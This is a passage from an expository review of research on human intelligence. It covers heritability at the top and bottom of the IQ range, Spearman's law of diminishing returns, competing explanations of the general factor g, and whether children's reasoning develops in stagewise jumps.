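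The twin data did not support Lykken's hypothesis either. Identical twins share every combination of genes and fraternal twins share few, so if he were right, identical twins should be more than twice as alike as fraternal twins. The correlation for belonging to the top group was 0.78 for identical twins, less than twice the 0.56 for fraternal twins. But people tend to marry partners of similar intelligence, which makes fraternal twins more alike, and Shakeshaft and colleagues accept that this could mask such an effect.

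Shakeshaft and colleagues conclude that the same causes operate at the top as elsewhere, but their estimates match less closely than this suggests. Their 95% confidence interval for group heritability runs from 0.28 to 0.52, while the heritability of differences across the whole sample was 0.58, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.63. Genes may therefore matter somewhat less at the top and family upbringing somewhat more, although the two figures measure slightly different things. An earlier study of 11,000 twin pairs, which they cite, drew the line at the top 15% and got closer figures, 0.50 for the top group and 0.55 overall. Even if genes and upbringing do contribute in different proportions at the top, that would not mean a new cause is at work there.

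A level that one person in twenty reaches is also far below genius. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton reserved the word "eminent" for 250 people in a million. Shakeshaft and colleagues calculate that finding even 200 pairs of twins at that level would require a population of 80 million. Something unusual could still happen at the very top, but it would not show that ordinary adults lack general intelligence.

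### Do people with intellectual disability owe it to different causes?

There is good evidence of a separate cause at the low end of the range, but only for some people. Intellectual disability is a lasting limitation in thinking that begins in childhood. Clinicians grade it as mild (an IQ of roughly 55 to 70), moderate, severe or profound. In 1938 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed that most intellectual disability is the low end of ordinary variation, but that severe disability has a separate cause.

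Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues (2016), in *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum*, tested his idea on more than a million pairs of siblings from military records in Sweden and Israel. They classified the roughly 3% of recruits with the lowest score on the nine-point scale as having mild disability. They identified severe disability from medical diagnoses and looked up the siblings' scores. The table converts their averages, and those of Shakeshaft and colleagues, to IQ points.

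| Group | Group's own average | Brothers or siblings | Fraternal twins | Identical twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5%, Sweden | 130 | 112 | 114 | 121 |
| Mild disability, Sweden | 68 | 86 | 82 | 76 |
| Mild disability, Israel | 65 | 84 | – | – |
| Severe disability, Sweden | 35 or less | 101 | – | – |
| Severe disability, Israel | 35 or less | 95 | – | – |

Brothers of men with mild intellectual disability have an average IQ of about 85, roughly halfway between the average for those men and the average for everyone else. Brothers of men in the top group show nearly the same pattern in the opposite direction. Among twins, the group heritability of mild disability was 0.46, compared with 0.55 for differences across the whole IQ range, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

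Severe disability doesn't fit this pattern, because in Sweden the siblings of severely disabled people had an average IQ of about 100. If many ordinary unfavourable genetic variants had caused the disability, the siblings would have inherited many of them too and scored far below average. Most severe disability must therefore come from something siblings don't usually share, such as a new mutation or a lack of oxygen at birth. Wright (2013) reported that sequencing had found new mutations in about half of people with severe disability who had no large genetic disruption.

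Penrose's claim that severe disability has a separate cause is better supported than his claim that mild disability has ordinary causes. If a condition runs in families much less than ordinary differences do, it must have different causes. If it runs in families to the same extent, the causes may be the same, but different causes may also happen to produce the same resemblance, as Reichenberg and colleagues acknowledge.

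They describe the siblings in both countries as indistinguishable from the population, but the Israeli siblings of people with severe disability averaged about 95. With 297 siblings, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Perhaps some of the severe disability ran in families, or perhaps the families differed in some other way. Selecting pairs in which only one sibling had a severe diagnosis would tend to hide a family pattern, because it left out families in which both did.

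Lichtenstein, Tideman and colleagues (2022), in *Familial risk and heritability of intellectual disability*, looked at siblings' diagnoses instead of their scores. Among 4.2 million people born in Sweden between 1973 and 2013, 37,787 had an intellectual disability. Full siblings of someone with mild disability were 9.2 times as likely as other people's siblings to have an intellectual disability. The figure was 8.1 for siblings of people with moderate disability, 6.8 for severe and 5.9 for profound.

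Severe disability therefore runs in families, but less strongly than mild disability does, and the siblings could still average an IQ of about 100. Around 0.9% of people in the Swedish study had a disability. Siblings of people with profound disability had 5.9 times that risk, or a little over 5%, so about 19 in 20 of them have no diagnosis. The siblings' risk also falls steadily from mild to profound disability, with no sign of a sharp boundary. We would expect the same pattern if causes that siblings don't share became more common as disability became more severe.

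Lichtenstein and colleagues estimate that genes account for 95% of the underlying liability to intellectual disability. Plomin (2022), in *The origins of intellectual disability*, urges caution, partly because the estimate relies on only 116 pairs of identical twins. In those pairs, if one twin had a disability, the other had a 73% chance of having one too, compared with 9% for fraternal twins. Genetic causes here can include mutations that are new to the family rather than inherited, because identical twins both carry any mutation that arose in the egg or sperm cell.

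Plomin nonetheless accepts Penrose's division. He treats the 90% of people with intellectual disability whose condition is mild or moderate as the low end of the normal range, and the 10% whose condition is severe or profound as a distinct group. If 0.9% of people have an intellectual disability, the distinct group is about one person in 1,100.

DNA evidence blurs even the line between mild and more severe intellectual disability. Urpa, Kurki and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence for the additivity of rare and common variant burden*, studied 1,096 people in northern Finland with intellectual disability or a related disorder, about half of whom had mild disability. Both the mild and the more severe groups carried more rare, damaging variants than the general population, and more of the common variants that each lower ability slightly. Rare variants were more frequent in the severe group, and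 Urpa and colleagues found a likely causal one in 32% of people with moderate to profound disability, compared with 24% of those with mild or unspecified disability.

The effects of rare and common variants added up, and neither changed the size of the other's effect. As an invented example, suppose a rare variant lowers IQ by 25 points. A carrier whose other genes and circumstances would have led to an IQ of 115 has an IQ of 90 and never sees a specialist, while a carrier who would have had an IQ of 90 has one of 65 and may receive a diagnosis.

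Urpa and colleagues recruited only people whose disability had no known cause. That rule excluded many of the clearest single-cause cases, so severe disability probably looks less distinct in their data than it is. They also had too few people with severe disability to rule out a difference in common variants between the groups.

### Does a separate cause mean a separate kind of mind?

Even if most severe disability has a separate cause, the people who have it need not have a different kind of mind. Height is a useful comparison. Reichenberg and colleagues cite a study in which the common genetic variants that affect height in the general population had the expected effects in tall people and most short people, but mattered less in the shortest 0.25%. Other causes are presumably at work in that group, but someone whose growth is restricted by a single mutation can still be measured on the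 same scale as everyone else.

Particular causes also don't correspond to particular levels of ability. According to the review *Advances in understanding*, faults in single genes can lead to anything from mild to severe disability. Some people who carry the variant behind a known syndrome even have IQs in the average range, according to *The impact of social-environmental factors on IQ in syndromic intellectual developmental disabilities*. Urpa and colleagues estimate that about one in ten human genes can lead to severe disability if disrupted. De Boeck and colleagues require the members of a category to be alike, but people whose similar scores have so many different causes may have little else in common.

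It would be just as wrong to infer a single kind of mind from a single set of causes. Ruscio and Wang note that small influences can produce distinct groups if they accumulate past a threshold. Each passenger adds only a little weight to a boat, for example, but enough of them will sink it. The family studies therefore cannot rule out a dividing line somewhere between mild disability and giftedness. But anyone who proposes one has to explain why the same small causes, which act on both sides of the line, produce a difference in kind at that point, and nothing in these studies suggests that they do.

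The adults most likely to lack general intelligence are those with the most severe disabilities, and research on test scores covers them least. Sweden exempted them from its military test. If between one person in 1,100 and one in 200 has a severe or profound disability, the sample of 2,173 Italians would have included only 2 to 11 such people even if it had been perfectly representative. A threshold could still separate this small group from everyone else, which would fit Ruthenis's view that nearly all people have the general mechanism, but not the view that a large share of adults lack it.

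Ordinary IQ tests could not settle whether adults divide into two kinds, even with a larger sample, because many people with severe disabilities score at the floor of the test or cannot complete it. Someone who answers none of the questions may lack the ability altogether, or may have too little of it to answer the easiest one.

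## Are people who score higher also more general?

IQ tests can show whether abilities correlate more strongly at some levels than at others, though they may not settle whether adults divide into two kinds. Suppose that high scorers had a general-purpose ability and everyone else had only separate skills. The high scorers with the strongest general ability would tend to do best on every test, while someone in the other group might be good with words but bad with shapes, or the reverse. Scores on different tests would therefore correlate more strongly among high scorers.

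In 1927 Charles Spearman reported that higher scorers were less general. Test scores correlated more closely among children then classed as "defective" than among ordinary children. He explained this by analogy with a steam engine, which doesn't go twice as fast when the stoker shovels in twice as much coal. Psychologists now call the pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns, although Arden and Plomin (2007) point out in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood* that he only suggested such a law might exist.

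### The law of diminishing returns

These two tables illustrate the law with invented correlations between three tests.

| Low-scoring group | Vocabulary | Block patterns | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Block patterns | 0.62 | – | 0.51 |
| Digit memory | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |
| *g* loading | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

| High-scoring group | Vocabulary | Block patterns | Digit memory |
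|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Block patterns | 0.33 | – | 0.20 |
| Digit memory | 0.25 | 0.20 | – |
| *g* loading | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

In the low-scoring group, someone with a good vocabulary for that group probably has a good memory too, but in the high-scoring group, vocabulary predicts memory poorly. The general factor accounts for about 57% of the differences in the first group's scores and 28% in the second's.

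The averages of the two tables, 0.56 and 0.26, come from real data. In 1989 the American psychologists Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel sorted people into five groups by their general knowledge and worked out the average correlation between tests in each group. Fogarty and Stankov (1995), in *Challenging the "Law of Diminishing Returns"*, quote the results for the Wechsler tests:

| | Lowest group | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest group |
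|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Adults | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Nearly two thirds of the fall occurs between the lowest group and the next, and there is no fall between the top two. Fogarty and Stankov note that the most convincing evidence for the law comes from comparing people with IQs below about 78 with those just above them.

Most later research has also found higher correlations between test scores among people of lower ability. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (Blum and Holling, 2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century. Correlations and *g* loadings fell as ability rose, and the size of the effect hardly changed over that period. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviewed 51 studies, chosen for their sound methods, with 264,300 participants. Most of these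 studies also supported the law.

*Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) describes a study that divided 10,535 Irish schoolchildren by their verbal reasoning scores. A single factor accounted for 43.6% of the differences on seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) reports curves fitted to the scores of 17,979 American children, who were tested repeatedly between kindergarten and fifth grade and were not divided into groups. In 26 of 34 cases, extra *g* made less difference at higher levels. In fifth-grade mathematics, for example, children one standard deviation below average on *g* scored nearly a whole standard deviation lower than children of average *g*, while those one above scored only about three quarters of a standard deviation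 higher.

Other studies did not find this effect. Facon (2004) found no convincing sign of the law in 574 French children aged 4 to 9, and according to Arden and Plomin, neither did a study of two samples of Danish conscripts, each of more than 25,000 men. *Spearman's law of diminishing returns in normative samples*, by Saklofske, Yang and colleagues, found no sign of it in the data used to standardise the Wechsler tests in several countries. Arden and Plomin's own study of British twins shows how a small effect can produce these conflicting results. They compared the lower and upper halves of the range at ages 7, 9 and 10, in two samples made by splitting up the twin pairs. The general factor was stronger in the lower half in all six comparisons, by between 0.4 and 4.7 percentage points, but the difference was statistically significant only at age 7.

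Even if the law holds, it doesn't make people who score higher less general in the sense that they can do fewer things. Someone who scores 140, 125 and 110 on three tests has a more uneven profile than someone who scores 72, 70 and 68, but is better at all three.

### How tests can create or hide the effect

Fogarty and Stankov think ordinary intelligence tests are too easy for able people, who get nearly everything right. The remaining differences between able people's scores are then mostly due to careless slips, which don't correlate from one test to the next. On hard enough tests, low scorers' results should be mostly chance. The law should then reverse, with scores correlating less among low scorers than among high scorers.

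Fogarty and Stankov tested 25 Australian schoolboys with IQs above about 112 and 20 with IQs below about 88. The boys did two tasks at once, such as looking for shapes hidden in a drawing while listening for a changed note in a tune. Scores on two of these double tasks correlated at 0.44 in the higher-IQ group and −0.02 in the lower-IQ group. With so few boys, this difference could be due to chance, and it was significant on only one of two statistical tests. Fogarty and Stankov also looked at speed tests with questions easy enough for anyone, where the general factor was about equally strong in 28 high scorers and 29 low scorers.

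The shape of the score distribution can also bias the result. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, simulated test scores and found that a slight tail of unusually high scores was enough to mimic the law, while a tail of unusually low scores mimicked its reverse. A test that is too easy normally has a tail of low scores, so this bias runs the opposite way to the one Fogarty and Stankov describe. The direction of the overall bias in a given set of tests is therefore hard to predict.

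Dividing people into groups by their total score also distorts the correlations between tests. Suppose a college admits only applicants whose marks in two exams add up to between 100 and 110. Anyone admitted with 80 in the first exam must have between 20 and 30 in the second, so the marks of those admitted will correlate negatively even if they are unrelated among applicants. Arden and Plomin avoided this by dividing the children by their score on one test and calculating the general factor from the other three.

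Some people score below their true ability because they are ill, bored or confused by the instructions. Someone with a fever does badly on every test, lands in the low group, and makes the scores there look more closely related than the abilities are. Sorjonen and Melin simulated 10,000 people whose abilities did not follow the law, then lowered everyone's scores by varying amounts to represent such disturbances, and the resulting scores did follow it. Newer statistical methods make this mistake less often, but when most people were barely affected and a few were badly affected, the simulated data passed all the newer checks 81% of the time.

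Sorjonen and Melin don't claim that this explains all the evidence. They say the "disturbance" could be a real weakness in some mental process that every test requires, in which case the law would be genuine. The evidence most likely reflects a small effect over most of the range and a larger one near the bottom, where one impairment may limit many abilities. None of the evidence suggests that general ability appears only among high scorers.

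### Uneven abilities and savants

A person's abilities can be very uneven even when test scores are positively correlated. If two tests correlate at 0.5, about a third of people will score at least 15 IQ points higher on one than on the other, and nearly one in twenty will have a gap of 30 points or more.

Savants are the extreme case, with one skill far above their other abilities, usually together with autism or an intellectual disability. Common savant skills are drawing from memory, playing music by ear and naming the day of the week for any date. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli studied a British man, Christopher, who could not look after himself and scored far below average on non-verbal tests, but had taught himself to read and translate more than fifteen languages with varying fluency.

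Brain damage can also remove one ability and spare the others. In 1953 surgeons removed tissue from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could not form lasting memories of new events, but two years later his IQ was 112.

These cases show that some skills depend on their own mechanisms, which can develop or fail separately. They don't refute *g*, because a correlation describes a tendency across many people and a few exceptions barely change it. They also don't show that savants lack general intelligence, since most savants can solve some problems on other kinds of test, and many have practised their special skill intensely.

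Ordinary children specialise too, but more mildly. Bardach and colleagues found that mathematical skill separate from *g* had almost no influence on mathematics scores at the start of kindergarten, but had a loading of 0.41 by fourth grade, while the *g* loading fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. In science and reading, though not in the memory test, subject-specific skill made more difference to children with low *g* than to children with high *g*, so knowing a subject well could partly make up for weaker general ability.

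### What produces the general factor?

The simplest explanation of *g* is that every mental test draws on one capacity, and some people have more of it. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Others have proposed processing speed, working memory or brain size. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) agrees that these all matter, but notes that psychologists don't generally accept any of them as the single cause. Three other theories explain *g* without a single capacity.

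**Sampling.** The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that correlations between test scores did not require a general factor (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009, *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*). He supposed that the mind has a great many small processes, which he called bonds, and that each test uses some of them. Imagine 1,000 bonds, where a separate coin toss decides each person's strength in each one. If one test uses 600 of them at random and another uses 500, they share 300 on average, so their scores correlate at 300/√(600 × 500), or about 0.55.

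That figure is also the product of two numbers, one for each test: √0.6 (0.77) and √0.5 (0.71). The correlation between any other pair of tests built this way is the same kind of product. The one-factor model predicts exactly this pattern, so a psychologist analysing the scores would extract a strong *g*, with loadings of 0.77 and 0.71 for these two tests. This *g* appears because the tests overlap, even though no process in this imaginary mind is general. *Measuring mental capacity* confirms that Thomson's model and Spearman's are statistically indistinguishable.

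Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that other psychologists have raised to sampling. Some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, although a narrow test should use few processes. Some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific skill, but it should lower performance on every test if each test uses hundreds of scattered processes. This last objection is stronger against a model in which the mind has no structure than against one in which its processes are partly grouped. Tredoux (2025) writes in *A gaggle of g's* that Thomson himself did not offer the model as a description of how the mind works, and thinks it amounts to Spearman's theory reached from another direction.

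Van der Maas and colleagues propose **mutualism**, the idea that abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as they develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. They compare the mind to a lake. Healthy lakes have clear water and plenty of fish and plants, so these measurements would correlate across lakes even though no single thing called "health" causes them all.

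In their model each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Without help it would stop at a limit of its own, *K*, set by things like the speed of the nerve cells it uses. Help from the other abilities raises the final level. With only two abilities, *x* and *y*, growth ends when

*x* = *K*₁ + *m* × *y* and *y* = *K*₂ + *m* × *x*,

where *m* is the strength of the help. Take two children with the same limit of 60 for spatial ability, and let *m* be 0.3. If one child's verbal limit is 100, her spatial ability ends up at 99. If the other's verbal limit is 60, his spatial ability reaches only 86. Across many children, verbal and spatial ability would correlate at about 0.55 even if the limits were completely unrelated.

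Mutualism implies that abilities should become more closely related as children grow up, but the evidence is mixed. Blum and Holling found that *g* loadings rise with age. Among Arden and Plomin's twins, the general factor accounted for 48% of the differences in their scores at age 7 and 54% at age 10, though the children took different tests at each age. Bardach and colleagues found no clear trend in *g* loadings between kindergarten and fifth grade.

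In their **process overlap theory**, the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway kept Thomson's idea that tests share processes but gave the processes more structure. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain it, all cognitive tests draw on one pool of general processes, mainly executive ones such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. This explains why scores on all the tests correlate positively. Only similar tests also share specialised processes, which explains why verbal tests cluster together, as do spatial tests.

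On this theory, a weak executive process is a bottleneck. Suppose that solving a problem takes both an executive step and a specialised step, so that the chance of success is the two chances multiplied together. Both people in this table are much better with words than with shapes:

| | Executive step | Verbal step | Spatial step | Verbal problems solved | Spatial problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
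| First person | 30% | 90% | 50% | 27% | 15% |
| Second person | 95% | 90% | 50% | 86% | 48% |

The first person's talent for words hardly shows, because most attempts fail at the executive step, while the second person's shows clearly. In a group with weak executive processes, those processes would largely decide every score, so the tests would correlate strongly. In a group with strong executive processes, specialised skills would matter more and the correlations would be lower. Process overlap theory therefore predicts the law of diminishing returns, including the steep change at the bottom.

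It is also the closest of the three to a general mechanism, because the executive processes serve many kinds of task. But there are several of these processes, none of them is *g*, and a person can be strong in one and weak in another.

### Why *g* is not a part of a mind

Several thermometers in a room agree because the room's temperature causes all their readings. Statisticians call this kind of measure reflective. They call a price index formative, because it is calculated from the prices of things like bread and rent and doesn't cause them. If Spearman was right, *g* is like the temperature. Kovacs and Conway (2019) think it is like the price index, and that an IQ is an index of several specific abilities. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that if mutualism is correct, looking for *g* itself in the genes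 or the brain is useless. Components such as working memory may still have a definite place there.

*Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, a reply to Kovacs and Conway, suggests that *g* may be an index of many things in biology and still behave as a single cause in psychology. Researchers can't decide between the competing views of *g* from test scores alone, because the views all predict much the same correlations.

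Even if a single capacity causes *g*, the factor would describe how people differ in that capacity, not what a mind needs to think. The factor's makeup can also change as people age. *Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* followed a group of Scots from age 70 to 82 and found that reasoning and other fluid abilities became more central to the general factor, while acquired knowledge became less so.

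Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, trace the confusion to an old split in psychology between people who study how thinking works and people who study how individuals differ. These two questions can have quite different answers. In a fleet of cars with identical engines, those with new tyres would brake, corner and pull away better than those with worn ones, so the three scores would correlate and a general factor would appear. That factor would measure the condition of the tyres, so we couldn't use it to learn anything about the engines.

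## Do children's reasoning abilities develop in jumps?

Psychologists can also study how a single mind develops. If general reasoning depends on a mechanism that people aren't born with, a child must acquire it at some point, and her abilities might then improve abruptly in many areas at once.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children's reasoning makes something like a jump several times in childhood. He divided development into four stages, and the age at which children reach each stage varies somewhat.

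| Stage | Usual age | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Birth to 2 | Acting on objects, and knowing that hidden ones still exist |
| Preoperational | 2 to 7 | Words, mental pictures and pretend play |
| Concrete operational | 7 to 11 | Logical reasoning about actual things |
| Formal operational | 11 onwards | Reasoning about abstract and imaginary cases, which some adults may never master |

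In one of Piaget's best-known tests, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, where it stands higher. Most five-year-olds say there is now more water. A few years later, the same children say the amount hasn't changed. Psychologists call this understanding conservation. Piaget thought the older child's whole way of thinking had reorganised, so the same logic should appear in her reasoning about number, weight and much else.

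His claim therefore has two parts, that the change is abrupt and that it is general. Even the first part is hard to check. Suppose twelve children each come to understand conservation overnight, one in each month of the year. The class average rises gradually, although every child has jumped. Conversely, a child who improves steadily will seem to jump if researchers test her once a year with a single pass-or-fail question. Researchers need to test the same children many times and to know what a real jump would look like.

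### The cusp model

In *Stagewise cognitive development* (1992), the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas, who later helped devise the mutualism theory of *g*, and his colleague Peter Molenaar proposed a way to recognise a jump in development. They used catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in causes can have sudden effects. For example, if you press a light switch gradually harder, it barely moves and then snaps over. To turn it back, you have to press firmly the other way, so for a range of pressures it may be on or off, depending on where it was before.

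Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, apply the simplest suitable model, the cusp, to conservation. Two things pull on the child's answer: the misleading look of the tall column of water, and her cognitive capacity. If both are weak, she guesses. If both are strong, she settles firmly on one answer or the other. The equation is

*X*³ − *aX* − *b* = 0,

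where *X* is her performance. Roughly, *b* is how far her capacity outweighs the misleading look, and *a* is how strongly the two conflict. An *X* of 0 means guessing, and a negative *X* means that she is wrong more often than a guesser would be, as children of four to six are on these tasks. The table gives the solutions for a weak and a strong conflict.

| *b* | Weak conflict (*a* = −3) | Strong conflict (*a* = 3), *b* rising | Strong conflict (*a* = 3), *b* falling |
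|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.8 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| −1 | −0.3 | −1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

When the conflict is weak, performance improves smoothly. When it is strong, performance hardly changes until *b* reaches 2, and then it jumps from −1 to 2. If *b* falls again, performance stays high until *b* reaches −2. Because *b* grows steadily before the jump, nothing new enters the child's mind when it happens. So the cusp model describes a performance threshold, and a jump of this kind would not be evidence of a new mechanism.

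If the model is right, children's scores should form two peaks with few scores in between, and individual children should jump from one peak to the other. The switch up and the switch back should also happen at different points, which is called hysteresis. Van der Maas and Molenaar list eight such signs in all, including unusually erratic answers around the time of the jump. They warn that two peaks and a jump are not enough to confirm the model, because very fast but smooth growth can produce both. They consider hysteresis much stronger evidence.

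### Conservation

Van der Maas and Molenaar had 101 children aged 6 to 10 take a conservation test on classroom computers 11 times in seven months. Most of the children answered the same way throughout, but 31 judged by the height of the water at some times and reasoned correctly at others. Of these, 24 improved sharply between one session and the next, within about three weeks. One child switched during a pause of about 30 seconds in a single session.

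Three weeks is long enough for learning to be fast but still gradual, as van der Maas and Molenaar accept. The scored questions were also versions of just two puzzles, so a small gain in understanding could turn nearly every answer from wrong to right.

Some of the children also went through a halfway stage in which they got only one of the two puzzles right. In the other puzzle, the amounts of water are different, but pouring brings them to the same height. These children answered "equal" to both, as if they had learned that pouring keeps equal amounts equal and then applied the idea too widely. This happened 27 times, 15 of them among the 31 changing children, seven of whom did it just before they began to answer correctly.

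The evidence for hysteresis was weak. An adult rolled a ball of clay into a sausage 10 cm long, lengthened it to 20, 40 and 80 cm, and then shortened it by the same steps, asking the child each time whether the clay's weight had changed. Of 65 children, 43 answered correctly every time. Eleven cases looked like a jump or hysteresis, and van der Maas and Molenaar call the results inconclusive.

### The balance scale

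Another of Piaget's tasks allowed a better test of hysteresis. A child looks at a picture of a balance scale with weights on pegs at various distances from the centre. A pin holds the scale still, and the child says which side would drop if someone took the pin out. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

The psychologist Robert Siegler found that children's answers fit four rules. A child using Rule I counts the weights and ignores distance. With Rule II, she also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. With Rule III, she always considers both but has no consistent method when they conflict. Rule IV is the correct method, which only a minority of adolescents and adults use.

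*Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II* (Jansen and van der Maas, 2001) reports two experiments, with 314 and 302 children aged 6 to 10. Part of the test in the first experiment was a series of nine pictures of a balance scale with equal weights on both sides. The difference in the weights' distance from the center grew from one peg to five and then shrank back to one. A child using Rule I always says that the scale will balance, while a child using Rule II is always right. The table shows three ways a child might change her answer during the series.

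| Difference in pegs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded sensitivity | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Hysteresis | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Sudden jump | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The first child notices distance whenever the difference is at least three pegs. The second needs a difference of four to notice it, but then keeps considering it until the difference falls to one. The third starts to use distance partway through and never stops.

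Jansen and van der Maas found four of the five signs they were looking for: two peaks in the scores, few scores between them, sudden jumps and hysteresis. They did not find the fifth, a sharper split in scores when there are more weights on the scale. They concluded that children's change from Rule I to Rule II is discontinuous.

The individual results from the first experiment are less clear. In *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, Schapiro and McClelland (2009) report that 26 of the 314 children showed a sudden jump, 7 showed hysteresis and 11 showed graded sensitivity. Half of the 26 jumpers got only the first picture wrong, so they may have already been fairly sensitive to distance and improved only slightly. Nine children also "jumped" in a control series in which only the shade of the weights changed.

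Some children also fell between the two peaks. The children took a short test before the series and another after it. On these tests, a child using Rule I normally scores 1 and a child using Rule II normally scores 4. About a fifth of the children scored 2 or 3 on the second test. Of the 54 children who rose from a score of 1, 31 rose to 2 or 3 and 23 rose to 4 or 5.

Schapiro and McClelland then asked whether a gradual learner could produce the same signs. They used a small artificial neural network, which contains no explicit rules and learns by slightly adjusting the strength of its connections after each example. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, had found no stage transitions in an earlier network of this kind. Schapiro and McClelland added random noise and let the network shift its attention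 between weight and distance in response to its own answers.

| | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Graded sensitivity | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Rise from 1 to 4 between the two tests | 6.7% | 0.4% |

If a gradual learner can show hysteresis, hysteresis in children doesn't prove that they learn in jumps. Schapiro and McClelland added the new features after the original network had failed to show hysteresis or jumps, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. The bottom row also suggests that some children jump in a way the network seldom does, and Schapiro and McClelland allow that a few children may really change abruptly.

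*Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003) presents a rival computer model that can also produce all three patterns, even though a child in that model either thinks of distance or doesn't. So we can't tell from the patterns alone whether the process behind them is graded or all-or-nothing.

The answer also depends on how researchers test children. *The Balance-Scale Task Revisited* (Hofman, Visser and colleagues, including Jansen and van der Maas, 2015) compared 779 children and teenagers who took a paper test with 808 children who played an online balance-scale game. Distinct rules best explained the answers on the paper test. In the game, which had a time limit, rewards and immediate feedback, no group of children clearly followed Rule I, II or IV, and children did better when the two sides of the scale differed more. But most of the players had practised on hundreds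 of problems, which may have taken many of them past the stage of using the simplest rules.

### Analogies

Psychologists have found similar signs in children's ability to solve analogies, such as "small triangle is to large triangle as small circle is to what?" Young children often pick something that resembles the circle, while older ones apply the change from the first pair to the second. *Detecting bimodality in the analogical reasoning performance of elementary school children* (Hosenfeld, van der Maas and van den Boom, 1997) analysed six sets of scores from children aged 5 to 11. In all six, a model with two groups of children fit the scores better than a model with one, though the fit was good in only three. In the largest set, about a quarter of the children solved 11% of the problems on average, and the rest solved 80%. That set combined children from three school years, each two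 years apart, which could have helped to create the separate groups.

One of their experiments gives better evidence of a switch. Some children explained their thinking aloud as they worked, and others of the same age and ability worked silently. The stronger group made up 46% of the children who worked silently and 79% of those who thought aloud, but the typical score within each group, weaker or stronger, was almost the same either way. Both typical scores should have been higher if thinking aloud had helped everyone a little, so the results suggest that it moved a third of the children from one way of solving the problems to the other.

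*Indicators of discontinuous change in the development of analogical reasoning* (1997) tested 80 children eight times in six months to see whether individual children's reasoning improves in jumps. The scores formed two clear peaks, but the evidence for a gap between them was weaker. The children who moved from one peak to the other did so suddenly. Around that time they also became slower and less consistent, as the cusp model predicts near a jump.

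A larger study found less orderly development. Stevenson and Hickendorff (2018), in *Learning to solve figural matrix analogies*, had 388 children aged 4 to 10 build their own answers to picture puzzles before and after training. They sorted the children into five phases, from copying part of the puzzle to advanced analogical reasoning, and expected most of them to pass through the phases in order. In fact the children took many different routes. (The statistical method divides children into distinct groups whether or not such groups exist, so the five phases are not evidence of five kinds of thinking.)

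This variety fits the overlapping waves view, which Siegler proposed in the 1990s. A child learning to add may count on her fingers for one sum, count up from the larger number for the next, and remember the answer to a third. Over the months she uses the better methods more often, but she still uses the older ones sometimes. Because the methods are distinct, her reasoning can change in kind from one sum to the next while her average score rises slowly. On this view, a sharp jump happens only when a new method replaces the old one quickly.

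### Gaps between stages on a Rasch scale

Some psychologists have looked for stages in the difficulty of tasks instead of in children's progress. They use the Rasch model, which puts people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale, so that

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

In *Does the Model of Hierarchical Complexity Produce Significant Gaps between Orders* (2014), Commons, Li and colleagues wrote questions at five levels about which treatments remove a stain from laundry, and gave them to 113 adults. A task belongs to the next level up if it combines tasks from the level below in an order that matters. For example, working out *a* × (*b* + *c*) is one level above addition and multiplication. Neighbouring questions within a level differed in difficulty by 0.03 to 0.08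 points on average, but the average gap between the hardest question at one level and the easiest at the next was 0.66 points. Commons and colleagues read these larger gaps as evidence of qualitative changes between levels.

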